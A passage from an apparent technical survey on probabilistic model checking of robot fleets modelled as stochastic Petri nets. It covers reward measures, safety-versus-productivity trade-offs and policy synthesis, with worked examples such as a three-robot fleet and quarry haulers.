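An until without a bound could take any number of steps, so the software solves equations instead. Take the probability that the three-robot fleet reaches a hazard before all its robots are stopped at the same time, which is P=? [¬all_stopped U hazard]. The calculation has three steps:

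1. Find the states where the probability is 0. These are the states from which no permitted path leads to a hazard. Here the only one is "all stopped", which breaks the condition on the left of the until.
2. Find the states where the probability is 1. These are the states from which the path cannot end up in a probability-0 state without passing a hazard. Here the only one is the hazard itself.
3. Write one linear equation for each remaining state and solve them together.

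Steps 1 and 2 use only the graph of possible moves, not their probabilities. Both steps save work and give exact results. Step 1 is also necessary for correctness, because without it a state that can only loop back to itself would have the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

Let a, b and c be the probabilities with no robot, one robot and two robots stopped. Each rate divided by the total rate out of the marking gives the probability of that move, so the equations are:

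a = 0.01 + 0.99b

b = (0.0002 + 0.5a + 0.0198c) / 0.52

c = (0.0001 + 0.5b) / 0.51

The solution is a = 0.932, b = 0.931 and c = 0.913. The fleet is much more likely to have an undetected fault at some point than to come to a complete standstill first.

In the same net, the graph alone shows that P=? [F hazard] evaluates to 1. The result would still be 1 if the monitor missed only one fault in a million, so safety requirements for repairable fleets nearly always need a time bound.

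The equations can also contain symbols instead of numbers. If, each second, the waiting shuttle gets into a conflict with probability c and crosses with probability d, the chance that it ever has a conflict is c/(c + d). Zhao and colleagues use such expressions to check an underwater robot during its mission. They do the symbolic calculation, which takes a lot of computation, before the robot leaves. After that, the robot's computer only has to insert the latest estimates into the finished expression, and the robot can abort the mission if the result violates a requirement.

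### Uniformisation and the 100-hour calculation

Time bounds in CSL need another method because the number of events in 100 hours is random. Uniformisation treats the number of events separately from the states they lead to.

We choose a rate q at least as high as the total rate out of any state. In the three-robot example, the highest total is 0.52 per hour, with one robot stopped, so q can be 0.52 per hour. We then treat events as occurring at rate q in every marking, with some of them changing nothing. With all robots working, real events occur at 0.03 per hour, so a fraction 0.03/0.52 of the events are real and the rest leave the fleet as it is. The added events don't alter the behaviour of the chain, but the number of events in a given time no longer depends on the marking. The table gives the probabilities of moving from one marking to another at a single event.

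| From | All working | One stopped | Two stopped | All stopped | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 0.9423 | 0.0571 | 0 | 0 | 0.00058 |
| One stopped | 0.9615 | 0 | 0.0381 | 0 | 0.00038 |
| Two stopped | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.0192 | 0.0190 | 0.00019 |
| All stopped | 0 | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.0385 | 0 |
| Hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let h(k) be the probability that the fleet is in the hazard after k events. Repeated multiplication with the table gives h(k), as for a bounded until in PCTL. The number of events in t hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so

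probability of a hazard within t hours = Σ e^(−qt) × (qt)^k / k! × h(k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum has infinitely many terms, but the software can stop once the remaining Poisson probabilities are negligible. For 100 hours, qt is 52, and stopping after k = 90 leaves an error of less than one in a million. h(k) is 0.0224 after 40 events, 0.0290 after 52 and 0.0356 after 64, and the weighted sum is 0.0290. This is almost three times the limit, so the requirement P≤0.01 [F≤100 hazard] fails.

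If the monitor detects faults with probability 0.997 instead of 0.99, the same calculation gives 0.0088, and the requirement holds. A rough calculation by hand confirms both results. On average, about 2.94 of the three robots are working. With the original monitor, each enters the hazard at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per hour, which gives 1 − e^(−0.0001 × 2.94 × 100) ≈ 0.029. With the better monitor, the rate per robot is 0.00003 and the result is 0.0088. The detection probability must be at least about 0.9966 to meet the bound.

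Hiring more repair crews would not reduce the probability of a hazard, because faster repairs keep more robots moving. With instant repairs, the probability would rise slightly, to 0.0296.

The work in uniformisation grows with qt, so a single fast event slows the whole calculation. The net avoids this by using immediate transitions. If the modeller had instead represented the monitor's one-second check as a timed transition at 3,600 per hour, q would have been at least 3,600, and 100 hours would have taken more than 360,000 rounds of multiplication instead of 90.

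To evaluate the S operator, the software solves balance equations, which set the flow into each marking equal to the flow out of it. With a perfect monitor, the fleet spends 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 times as long with one robot stopped as with none, 0.0024 times as long with two stopped and 0.00005 times as long with three. At most one robot is therefore stopped for 1.06/1.06245 of the time, which is the 99.8% given above.

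### Minimum and maximum probabilities

If the model contains choices, the queries Pmin=? and Pmax=? return the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies. For a conflict involving the shuttle, the lowest probability is 0.0033, from always creeping, and the highest is 0.005, from going at once.

Showing that something bad is unlikely requires its maximum probability over all policies, because a bound such as P≤0.004 [F conflict] has to hold under every policy. The minimum is used to show that something good, such as reaching a safe stop, is likely. The minimum probability of a conflict supports a safety claim only if the shuttle's software follows the policy that achieves it.

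Once the engineer has fixed the policy, no choices remain, so the minimum and maximum are equal. Zhao and colleagues use a policy supplied by a separate planner, which turns the decision process into an ordinary Markov chain. They suggest adding transitions to hazardous states that the planner's model may have left out.

Choices can also enter a model through the control program. In the agents of Izzo and colleagues, an event such as a new sensor reading triggers a plan. The program compiles into a Markov chain if every plan has its own trigger, but into a decision process if two plans share one, because the program then doesn't specify which plan to run. Separate triggers take more effort to design but may make checking faster.

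Nets with both open choices and exponential delays need a combination of methods. *Model Checking Algorithms for Markov Automata* (2012) interleaves techniques for PCTL on models with choices and techniques for CSL on a related class of timed models. Deadlines are harder to check in these nets than in a plain Markov chain, because the best choice can depend on how much time is left. A robot that has to reach its charger within ten minutes might start on the quiet route and switch to the crowded short cut if it is running late.

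### What CSLTA and HASL add

A CSL formula can have only one time interval inside each P, which rules out some ordinary requirements. Suppose a robot with a failing brake radios another robot to keep clear. The message should arrive within five seconds, and the acknowledgement should be back within seven seconds of the start. The engineer needs the probability that a single run meets both deadlines. Donatelli, Haddad and Sproston, in *Model checking timed and stochastic properties with CSLTA*, show that CSL cannot express a requirement of this form.

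Nesting one P inside another does not solve the problem. The nested formula would bound the probability that the message arrives within five seconds in a state from which the acknowledgement follows within two more seconds with probability at least p. The requirement contains no such p, and the formula gives the wrong result. If both delays are exponential with a mean of one second, the probability of meeting both deadlines is 0.989. The acknowledgement follows within two seconds of the message with probability 0.865, regardless of when the message arrives. The nested formula therefore yields 0.993 for any p up to 0.865, and zero for any larger p. It also ignores the extra time that an early message leaves for the reply.

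CSLTA replaces the path formula with a timed automaton, a small diagram of locations and arrows that follows the run of the Markov chain. The automaton has a clock that the arrows can test and reset. The relevant probability is the total probability of all runs that bring the automaton to its final location. For the radio message, the arrow to "received" can be taken only while the clock is below five, and the arrow from there to "acknowledged" only while it is below seven.

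Donatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference from CSL with a system that can be working, degraded or failed. One requirement is that the system works for at least a given time before it degrades, then stays degraded for at least another given time before it fails. The automaton resets its clock when the system degrades. For a robot, the second period might be the time that staff need to clear an aisle. CSL cannot express the simpler condition that the system goes once from working to degraded to failed and takes at least a given time overall, because its until formula also accepts runs that switch back and forth between working and degraded. Their earlier paper, *CSLTA*, gives the example of a system that must be in one set of states at time 5, another at time 7 and a third at time 20.

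The automata must have a single clock and be deterministic, so that each run of the chain corresponds to at most one run of the automaton. The software combines the two and computes the probability of reaching the final location. The clock imposes fixed deadlines, so the combined process isn't a Markov chain, but established methods can handle it. CSLTA can express everything that CSL can, and checking a formula translated from CSL takes no more computation than checking the original. CSL's original definition did allow a sequence of timed untils inside one P. But according to Donatelli and colleagues, the proof that software could check such formulas relied on results from number theory, while checking the later, narrower version needs only the standard methods of performance evaluation.

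The hybrid automata stochastic language (HASL) is more expressive. *HASL* defines a formula as an automaton that selects runs and an expression for the quantity to estimate. The automaton can have variables that grow at different rates in different situations, so it can add up a robot's hours of downtime or the distance it has driven during a run. The expression can be an average as well as a probability, and it can be restricted to certain runs. *Cosmos* (Ballarini and Barbot, 2021), which describes a tool for checking HASL formulas on GSPNs, gives the example of delivery times for goods that were out of stock when ordered. A fleet operator could similarly estimate the average wait for repair among robots that stopped while the crew was busy.

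HASL also isn't limited to Markov chains, so the net can contain a battery that lasts exactly eight hours. Ballarini and Barbot report that an extension of Cosmos simulates a detailed physical model inside a random environment and has been applied to autonomous vehicles. However, Cosmos relies on statistical model checking, so its results are estimates. The modeller also has to assign probabilities to all the choices in the net before simulating it, and so cannot compute the worst case over those choices.

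## Rewards and costs: measuring energy, work and risk along the way

A fleet that stays parked all day satisfies any bound on the probability of a collision. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) gives the similar example of a vehicle that keeps going in circles, which is safe but unacceptable. To distinguish such a fleet from a useful one, the model must also track quantities such as work done or energy used. Modellers track these by attaching numbers called rewards to the model. Engineers call the joint study of performance and dependability "performability", and *Model checking for performability* (Baier, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) gives a short history of how model checking came to cover it.

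There are two kinds of reward:

- A rate reward accumulates for as long as the net stays in a marking. If the rate equals the number of tokens in Working, the three-robot fleet collects three robot-hours per hour while all its robots work and two while one is stopped.
- An impulse reward accrues each time a transition fires. A reward of 1 on "repair" counts repairs, and a reward of 40 gives their cost if each one costs $40.

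The total reward of a run is the sum of each rate multiplied by the time spent at that rate, plus all the impulses. A cost is calculated the same way, but the engineer wants it to be low. The PRISM manual page *Costs and rewards* gives two common examples: a rate of 1 in every state measures elapsed time, and an impulse of 1 on every transition labelled "fail" counts failures. One model can have several reward structures, and the engineer names the one to use in each formula.

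Ciardo, Muppala and Trivedi (1991), in *On the Solution of GSPN Reward Models*, added both kinds of reward to generalised stochastic Petri nets. Immediate transitions can have impulse rewards too. Kuntz and Haverkort, in *GCSRL*, show how to keep these rewards when the software removes vanishing markings. The software adds up the impulses along each path through them and attaches the sum to the direct move that replaces the path. A reward of 1 on "catch" therefore becomes a reward of 1 on the move from three working robots to two.

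### The R operator

The operator R works like P but refers to an expected reward instead of a probability. R≤50 [C≤8] requires the average cost accumulated over the first eight hours to be at most 50, and R=? [C≤8] returns that average. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* lists several forms, and four of them matter most for fleets. The last column of the table uses the number of working robots as the reward.

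| Formula | Meaning | Three-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| R=? [F hazard] | Reward collected before the first hazard | 10,000 robot-hours |
| R=? [C≤8] | Reward collected in the first eight hours | 23.6 robot-hours |
| R=? [I=8] | Reward of the state at hour eight | 2.93 robots |
| R=? [S] | Long-run average | 2.94 robots |

The long-run average needs a version of the net in which the hazard is not absorbing. In this version, somebody notices each missed fault at once and sends the robot to the repair queue.

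Rewards can also measure risk by counting how often something happens. For a robot on a grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues require the expected number of visits to a hazardous square in the first 20 steps to be at most 1.5. Dong and colleagues give each of a robot's states a risk level based on its distance from the nearest obstacle. The risk is negligible beyond three metres, and the level rises with each metre closer. They measure the robot's resilience by its total deviation from a route that stays at the negligible level.

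### Hours and robot-hours before the first hazard

To compute the expected reward before a target, the software solves one equation per state, as it does for an until without a bound. Let x(s) be the expected reward from state s onwards, with x = 0 in the target. For a continuous-time chain,

x(s) = r(s)/E(s) + Σ p(s,s′) × (i(s,s′) + x(s′)), summed over the next states s′

Here r(s) is the rate reward, E(s) is the total rate of leaving s, p(s,s′) is the probability that s′ comes next, and i(s,s′) is the impulse reward on that move. The first term is the average reward collected during one stay in s, since a stay lasts 1/E(s) on average.

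With a rate reward of 1 everywhere, x is the mean time to the first hazard. Let t₀ to t₃ be this time when zero to three robots are stopped:

t₀ = 1/0.03 + 0.99t₁

t₁ = (1 + 0.5t₀ + 0.0198t₂) / 0.52

t₂ = (1 + 0.5t₁ + 0.0099t₃) / 0.51

t₃ = 1/0.5 + t₂

Substituting from the bottom up gives 0.010404t₀ = 35.392, so t₀ is about 3,402 hours. Starting with all three robots stopped adds only four hours.

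For robot-hours of work, the number of working robots replaces the 1 in each equation:

w₀ = 3/0.03 + 0.99w₁

w₁ = (2 + 0.5w₀ + 0.0198w₂) / 0.52

w₂ = (1 + 0.5w₁ + 0.0099w₃) / 0.51

w₃ = w₂

The solution is exactly 10,000 for all four. In the second equation, for example, (2 + 5,000 + 198)/0.52 = 10,000. This is because each working robot enters the hazard at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, so the fleet works 10,000 robot-hours on average before one robot enters it. The repair rate affects how long the fleet takes to work those hours, but not how many it works. Dividing 10,000 by 3,402 gives 2.94, the average number of robots working.

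### A stricter monitor

Suppose the operator can buy a stricter monitor that detects 99.7% of faults instead of 99%, but also mistakenly stops each healthy working robot at a rate of 0.05 per hour. There are five false stops for every real fault, and each false stop occupies the repair crew for as long as a real one.

Undetected faults now occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003 per robot-hour, so the fleet works an average of 1/0.00003 ≈ 33,333 robot-hours before the first hazard. Each working robot leaves service at a total rate of 0.06 per hour. The balance equations from the previous section give 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 times as much time with one robot stopped as with none, 0.0864 times as much with two stopped and 0.0104 times as much with three. The average number of working robots is (3 + 2 × 0.36 + 0.0864)/1.4568 = 2.61.

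| | Standard monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots working | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| Robot-hours before the first hazard | 10,000 | 33,333 |
| Hours before the first hazard | 3,402 | 12,756 |
| Robot-hours in an eight-hour shift | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Probability of a hazard in a shift | 0.0024 | 0.00065 |

The strict monitor makes the fleet 3.3 times safer per robot-hour but 3.75 times safer per hour. The difference comes from robots standing idle, which the operator could have achieved just by switching some of them off. Hours before a hazard are therefore a poor measure for comparing monitors, because a monitor that never let a robot move would have an infinite score. Robot-hours before a hazard avoid this problem but don't account for lost work. The figure would still be 33,333 if the monitor stopped every healthy robot five times an hour, so the operator needs separate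 measures of risk and work.

### Three ways to state the trade-off

The software could also switch between the two monitors according to how many robots are stopped. This allows eight policies, since it can use either monitor when zero, one or two robots are stopped. The table shows the four worth considering.

| When the fleet uses the strict monitor | Average number working | Hazards per 10,000 hours |
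|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Only while all robots work | 2.72 | 1.19 |
| Until two robots are stopped | 2.63 | 0.83 |
| Always | 2.61 | 0.78 |

The strict monitor does the least harm while all the robots are working, because the crew is then free to attend to a robot that the monitor stops by mistake. When the crew is busy, the robot has to queue.

One way to choose a policy is to set a safety bound and maximise the work done within it. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, call this a numerical query. If the limit is one hazard per 10,000 hours, the best policy in the table is the third, with 2.63 robots working. Mixing policies does better: if the fleet follows the second policy 47% of the time and the third 53% of the time, it averages 2.67 robots working and exactly one hazard per 10,000 hours. The optimum under a bound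 often needs such mixing or randomising. A regulator might object that the fleet exceeds the limit almost half the time and meets it only on average.

A weighted sum instead combines both quantities, for example as robot-hours worked minus c for every hazard. If c is below about 1,270 robot-hours, the best policy is never to use the strict monitor. Above that, the best policy is the second in the table up to about 2,460, the third up to about 3,360, and then the fourth. No value of c makes the mixture above the only best policy. At about 2,460 it ties with the second and third policies and every other mixture of them, and at any other value one of the four policies is better.

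The engineer can also compute the whole Pareto curve, the set of results that no policy can improve in one respect without making another worse. Here it consists of the four points in the table and the straight lines between them. The other four switching policies lie off the curve, because one of these four or a mixture of two does better. Forejt and colleagues point out that the achievable results of a Markov decision process form a convex set, so the curve can't bend inwards. Their algorithm therefore finds the curve by optimising a series of weighted sums of the objectives. On their benchmarks it was up to 150 times faster than earlier methods based on linear programming, such as the one in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008). It could also handle deadlines.

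A trade-off curve can have more than two dimensions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show one for a mobile robot that can choose between ways of working out its position. Its three axes are avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy. The operator still has to choose a policy, but the curve shows what must be given up for a given amount of safety. Going from the third policy to the fourth, for example, reduces hazards by 6% and the work done by 0.6%.

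### What goes wrong when a collision only has a price

The weighted sum is the simplest of these methods. Many planners use something like it, with a positive reward for each delivery and a large penalty for each collision, but this has several problems.

When an operator puts a price on hazards, the safety of the best policy depends on how much the robots earn. Suppose the operator prices a hazard at $50,000 and a robot-hour earns $20. A hazard is then worth 2,500 robot-hours, and the best policy is to use the strict monitor until two robots are stopped. In December, demand rises and a robot-hour earns $50. A hazard is now worth only 1,000 robot-hours, so the best policy is never to use the strict monitor. Hazards become 3.5 times as frequent, although people in the aisles are as easily hurt as before. If the operator had set a safety bound instead of a price, the higher earnings would not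 have changed the number of hazards.

The choice of policy can also be sensitive to the price put on a hazard, which nobody knows well. At $20 per robot-hour, the best policy changes at about $25,000, $49,000 and $67,000 per hazard, and a careful estimate of the price could easily fall anywhere in that range. Another objection is that a sum lets deliveries compensate for injuries, even though the operator receives the income and somebody else suffers the injury.

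PRISM requires accumulated rewards to be non-negative. Mixing positive and negative rewards causes problems in cumulative properties, according to a reply in *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, a discussion about a model of a car on PRISM's user forum. The reply recommends modelling the penalty as a separate positive cost and minimising it.

Putting a price on hazards still has two advantages over only setting a bound. A bound already implies a price, because the limit of one hazard per 10,000 hours makes the operator give up about 2,460 robot-hours for the last hazard avoided. Stating that price can reveal that a company spends far more to prevent an injury in one warehouse than in another. A price also gives the operator a reason to keep improving after the fleet meets the bound. Under the bound alone, a policy with 0.99 hazards would beat one with 0.1 if it did slightly more work. An operator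 can combine the two by setting a bound that the fleet must never exceed and a price that rewards further reductions.

### Equal averages and different tails

The R operator only returns averages, which can hide rare but severe outcomes. Suppose a robot can take two routes to its charger. The main aisle always takes 10 minutes. The shortcut takes 9 minutes on 99% of trips, but 109 minutes on the other 1%, when a door is blocked. Both routes take 10 minutes on average, since 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 109 = 10. But if the robot has 30 minutes of battery left, taking the shortcut gives it a 1% chance of running out before it reaches the charger.

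The operator therefore needs the probability that the cost stays below a limit. Continuous stochastic reward logic (CSRL) extends CSL for this purpose. Its until operator bounds both time and accumulated reward, and a run must satisfy both bounds.

For example, a robot waits for a lift, which takes two minutes on average and uses no energy. It then drives to its destination, which also takes two minutes on average and uses one unit of energy per minute. Both delays are exponential. The requirement is to arrive within six minutes and use at most three units of energy:

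P≥0.7 [true U(time ≤ 6, energy ≤ 3) arrived]

The robot arrives in time with probability 80.1%, uses at most three units of energy with probability 77.7%, and does both with probability 70.2%, which meets the requirement. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 62.2%, which would not meet it. The product is too low because it assumes that the two events are independent, but a long drive uses up both time and energy, so the robot tends to miss both limits together.

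Kuntz and Haverkort extend CSRL to models with immediate transitions, so that a formula can also limit how many times such a transition fires. In one of their formulas, a computer must finish a job within 75 time units with at most two disastrous failures. Checking time and reward bounds together takes much more computation than checking averages. Their model had only twelve states, but checking the three formulas with reward bounds took between 14 and 72 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, while a formula about long-run availability took less than a millisecond.

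To find a quantile, the engineer instead fixes the probability and computes the limit, for example the smallest amount of energy that is enough for 99.9% of trips. Muhammad (2020), in *Algorithms for Reachability Problems on Stochastic Markov Reward Models*, motivates such questions with a robot that leaves its charging station to inspect a series of structures. Each movement uses a random amount of energy, and the operator wants to know how likely the robot is to run out. Muhammad treats energy as a reward with its own probability distribution, because answering this by recording the remaining energy in the state can make the model far too large.

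In the three-robot fleet, hazards occur at a constant rate per robot-hour, so the number of robot-hours before the first one follows an exponential distribution with mean 10,000. The 10% quantile is only about a tenth of that mean: there is a 10% chance that the first hazard comes within 1,054 robot-hours, or about 45 shifts. With the strict monitor, this quantile rises to 3,512 robot-hours.

Quantiles can mislead too, because they leave out everything beyond the chosen probability. The 99% quantile is 10 minutes for the main aisle and 9 minutes for the short cut, so the short cut looks better. The 99.5% quantiles are 10 and 109 minutes. An engineer unsure which level to choose can also compute the average over the worst 1% of trips, which is again 10 minutes for the main aisle and 109 for the short cut.

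### Targets that may never be reached

An engineer might try to find the driverless shuttle's average time to cross the junction with the query R=? [F crossed] and a reward of 1 per second. PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. If the shuttle always creeps forward, one run in 300 ends in a conflict and never reaches "crossed", so the result is infinity. The 3.3 seconds given earlier is the average time until the shuttle has either crossed or had a conflict.

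PRISM's FAQ justifies this convention by noting that a run that never reaches its target would usually accumulate reward forever, as it does when the reward is time. An infinite time to the goal is therefore the right answer for the vehicle that goes in circles. Without the convention, a robot that parks forever and uses no energy would have the lowest possible energy total for its journey.

PLASMA Lab's *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes a simulation-based tool that handles this differently. If a run misses the target, the tool counts the reward up to the run's last state. It can therefore return a small number where another tool returns infinity for what looks like the same question.

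If the model contains choices, the minimum expected reward is finite only if some policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the maximum is finite only if every policy does. No policy guarantees that the shuttle crosses, so every policy has an infinite expected time and the query can't be used to rank them. In other models the convention can favour an absurd policy, such as one that is certain to get a robot to its target after a year over one that gets it there within a minute with probability 0.999999 but otherwise never does.

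The engineer can change the target to "crossed or conflict", which the shuttle is certain to reach. But the measured time then ends at a conflict as well as at a successful crossing, so the fastest policy is to go at once, with a conflict probability of 0.005. The query therefore needs a separate bound on the probability of conflict. With a bound of 0.004, the shortest average time is 2.4 seconds, which the shuttle achieves by going at once on a random 40% of crossings and creeping on the rest. An engineer who doesn't want the shuttle to choose at random can have it creep for up to three seconds and then go, which takes 2.53 seconds on average and has a conflict probability of 0.0039.

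## Choosing actions for a robot team: from checking a plan to computing one

Strategy synthesis, in which software computes a policy instead of checking one, also works on Petri nets if the engineer does not fix the robots' choices of action in advance.

### Comparing plans written by hand

Without a method for computing a plan, an engineer has to write several and compare them. Costelha and Lima did this for their soccer robot. One layer of their model describes the environment, such as the ball's movements, another describes the robot's actions, and a third holds the plan. The robot runs the plan layer directly, while the environment layer is used only for analysis. The combined layers give a Markov chain, which a software tool uses to compute how likely the robot is to score and how soon.

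Costelha and Lima tested three plans for choosing between carrying the ball towards the goal and shooting at once, on a field where the ball also moves for reasons outside the robot's control:

| Plan | Highest probability of scoring | Time until it reaches 1% | Time until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0.68 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Carry half the time | 0.68 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Always shoot at once | 0.66 | 0.83 | 10.7 |

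Shooting immediately gives the best chance of a very early goal but takes the longest to reach a 50% chance of scoring. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of plan. When Costelha and Lima left failed shots out of the model, the probability of scoring for a robot that always carries the ball rose from 0.68 to 0.75. They also assumed the model's rates instead of measuring them.

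The three plans differ in a single number. A plan could also make the choice depend on the situation, but two options in each of 20 markings would give more than a million plans, too many to test one by one. Costelha and Lima suggested using the Markov chain to compute the best action for every state, but left this for future work.

### Immediate transitions as actions

To compute a policy, the engineer removes the weights from the immediate transitions that represent the robots' options, so that a controller can choose among them. The net is then a Markov automaton. If the question involves no deadlines, the software can reduce the automaton to a Markov decision process by ignoring how long each race between timed transitions lasts and keeping only the probability that each transition fires first.

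Suppose three robots serve a conveyor belt that never stops, so one of them must always stand under it. The belt takes four minutes on average to fill a robot. The full robot then leaves, the next robot in the queue takes its place, and the full one returns to the queue after two minutes on average. A robot in the queue can run an errand, which takes one minute on average. The fleet earns a point for each finished errand and each time a robot from the queue replaces a full one. The fleet fails if a full robot leaves when the queue is empty.

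With exponential delays, the rates of filling, returning from a delivery and finishing an errand are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. One robot is always under the belt, so the state depends on the other two. Let the letters stand for the expected number of points still to come:

- a: both are in the queue
- b: one is in the queue and one is delivering
- c: one is in the queue and one is on an errand
- d: both are delivering
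- e: one is delivering and one is on an errand
- g: both are on errands

The equations are:

a = max(1 + b, c)

b = max((1 + d + 2a)/3, e)

c = max((1 + e + 4(1 + a))/5, g)

d = 4b/5

e = (2c + 4(1 + b))/7

g = 8(1 + c)/9

Each "max" compares keeping a robot in the queue with sending it on an errand. For example, in the equation for b, if the robot stays in the queue, either the full robot departs next, with probability 1/3, or the delivering robot returns next, with probability 2/3. If the robot goes on an errand, the state changes immediately to the one with value e.

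Software usually solves such equations by value iteration. It sets all the values to zero, recomputes each one from the previous values, and repeats this until they hardly change. Here it gives a = c = 29.9, b = 27.7, d = 22.1, e = 24.9 and g = 27.5. The larger side of each "max" determines the policy. With both robots in the queue, one should go on an errand (29.9 points against 28.7). With only one in the queue, it should stay there.

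Keeping a robot in the queue means letting time pass even though an action is available. This is not possible in a standard GSPN, because immediate transitions always fire before timed ones. Every robot that could run an errand would leave at once, the queue would always be empty, and the fleet would earn only 8 points on average before it failed. A planning model therefore needs an extra action, "wait", which lets time pass until one of the timed transitions fires.

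### A net for haulers in a quarry

In *Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertain Travel Times and Safety Constraints*, Mansouri, Lacerda and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to driverless electric haulers that carry gravel in a quarry. The primary crusher continuously drops gravel from a conveyor belt. If no hauler is underneath, the gravel piles up, blocks access to the crusher and halts the whole process. Gravel from a secondary crusher can wait because staff load it by hand. Both kinds of gravel go to the same unloading station.

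The net follows the map of the site, with a place for each location and each route between two locations. Each hauler is a token, and a journey takes two transitions. The first moves the token from the starting location to the route, and the second moves it from the route to the destination. The second transition is always timed, because nobody controls how long the drive takes. The first is immediate where the controller can send the hauler off. At the primary crusher it is timed, because a hauler has to stay until it is full and then leave.

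The haulers are interchangeable, so the policy depends only on how many are in each place, which keeps the model smaller when the team is large. For example, a command might be to send any hauler at the junction to the secondary crusher. The controller can also send a new command whenever one hauler arrives, whereas in the usual decision process for several robots, all of them finish their current actions before any of them starts a new one.

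To get the rates, Mansouri and colleagues ran a detailed simulation of the site for about an hour per team size, with a controller that chose destinations at random. They then fitted an exponential distribution to the durations of each journey. The simulation included the haulers' acceleration and how they give way to each other, so the fitted rates reflect traffic delays as well as distance. The time under the crusher is fixed in reality, but they approximated it with three exponential stages. With a filling time of 30 seconds, the model gives a 19% chance that a hauler is full within 15 seconds. This may make the computed policy more cautious than necessary.

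The safety requirement is that the marking must have at least one token at the primary crusher. Any reachable marking without a token there is a failure marking. The controller collects a reward each time a hauler sets off for the unloading station, and the software searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward before the first failure.

This total is finite only because every policy eventually fails. The controller can start only a limited number of journeys before it has to wait for a timed transition, and the one that fires first may take a hauler away from the crusher. Exponential delays can be arbitrarily short, so eventually several haulers will fill up and leave before another returns. In a real quarry, where filling takes a fixed time, a good schedule might never fail.

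The policy may also make a hauler wait when it is free to go. Mansouri and colleagues allow this so that some robots can find out more about what the others are doing before they commit. For instance, a hauler at a junction might wait until another has safely reached the crusher before leaving for the secondary crusher.

### What happened in the quarry

Mansouri and colleagues compared the computed policy with a rule from industrial practice. Under that rule, a hauler goes to the secondary crusher whenever at least one other hauler is queueing behind the one at the primary crusher. The rule ignores travel times, so it applies even when a replacement will arrive too late.

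The simulated team had four or five haulers, and filling one took 30 or 45 seconds. The researchers delayed each journey with probability 0.5, by 6, 8, 10 or 12 seconds depending on the problem. They ran each policy 15 times on each problem. A run lasted ten minutes, but it ended early and counted as a failure if the primary crusher was left without a hauler.

The computed policies were on average 64% more successful than the hand-written rule. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If it means percentage points, the rule must have succeeded in at most 36% of its runs. The rule did better when filling took 45 seconds, because the haulers then spent more time queueing.

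With five haulers, the computed policies and the rule collected similar rewards, even though many runs under the rule ended early. The computed policies did so while keeping more haulers in the queue, which could have reduced the amount of gravel delivered. Mansouri and colleagues expect the computed policies to collect more reward than the rule in longer runs.

The result is good evidence that accounting for travel times helps, but ten minutes is a short test, covering 13 to 20 changes of hauler at the crusher. If a policy succeeded in 95% of ten-minute runs and the risk of failure stayed constant, it would have a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour shift.

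### Reward before failure and the probability of failure

Maximising the reward earned before failure is a different objective from limiting the probability of failure. Every policy in the quarry model eventually fails with probability 1, so the planner cannot keep the overall probability of failure below 1. Failure affects the planner's choice of policy only because it stops the reward.

The conveyor belt example shows how much the two objectives can differ. The table compares the computed policy with one that never sends a robot on an errand. Both start with two robots in the queue.

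| Policy | Points before failure | Average time before failure | Probability of failure within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errands | 16 | 68 minutes | 11% |
| An errand when two robots are in the queue | 30 | 30 minutes | 27% |

The computed policy earns nearly twice as many points but fails more than twice as often. If the operator required a failure probability of at most 15% within ten minutes, only the policy without errands would pass.

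The objective can also be wrong in the other direction. It doesn't count time, so it ranks 31 points collected over a year above 30 points collected in half an hour. The same policy is best under both objectives if all policies earn reward at the same steady pace and each fails at a constant rate, because the policy that earns the most reward is then the one that fails least often.

The choice is reasonable for the quarry because a blocked crusher mainly reduces production, which the reward measures. It would be a poor choice if failure meant that a hauler hit someone, because the reward would count the injury only as lost production. An operator would then want the policy with the highest output among those that keep the probability of a collision during a shift below a limit. But such a limit involves a deadline, the end of the shift, and Mansouri and colleagues leave more general requirements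 to future work.

Researchers also study planning up to a deadline outside Petri nets. In *Time-bounded planning with uncertain task duration distributions* (Staniaszek, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025), a robot must gather as much reward as possible from tasks at many locations before its time runs out. The conditions for each task, such as how well the robot will know its own position, can be predicted but not known in advance. The abstract describes a single robot and doesn't mention Petri nets.

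### Monitoring tasks that never end

Some fleets have tasks with no natural end point, such as watching for floods or forest fires. *Long-Run Multi-Robot Planning With Uncertain Task Durations* (Azevedo, Lacerda and colleagues, 2020) therefore maximises the long-run average reward. Its nets have rewards on places as well as on immediate transitions. A place earns its reward per unit of time while it holds at least one token, so a second robot at the same location adds no reward. This suits monitoring, where one robot per location is enough.

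Azevedo and colleagues require the net to be reversible, meaning that every marking can be reached from every other. This rules out nets in which the fleet could become trapped in one of several separate groups of markings. In such a net, the long-run average would depend on which group the fleet ended up in, and extracting a policy from the result would be harder.

This restriction is serious for safety work because it rules out absorbing hazard markings. The three-robot example would qualify only in its repairable version, since such a net cannot include a collision that destroys a robot. The quarry method requires the opposite, a failure that no policy can avoid forever.

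Azevedo and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots. The map had six locations and a charging station, and three of the locations needed monitoring, with different priorities. The robots started at the charging station with random battery levels, and the simulation added noise to their measurements. They compared the method with a hand-written policy that sent robots to the three locations in order of priority, skipping any location that another robot occupied or was heading for. This policy sent the fourth robot to wait near the most important location.

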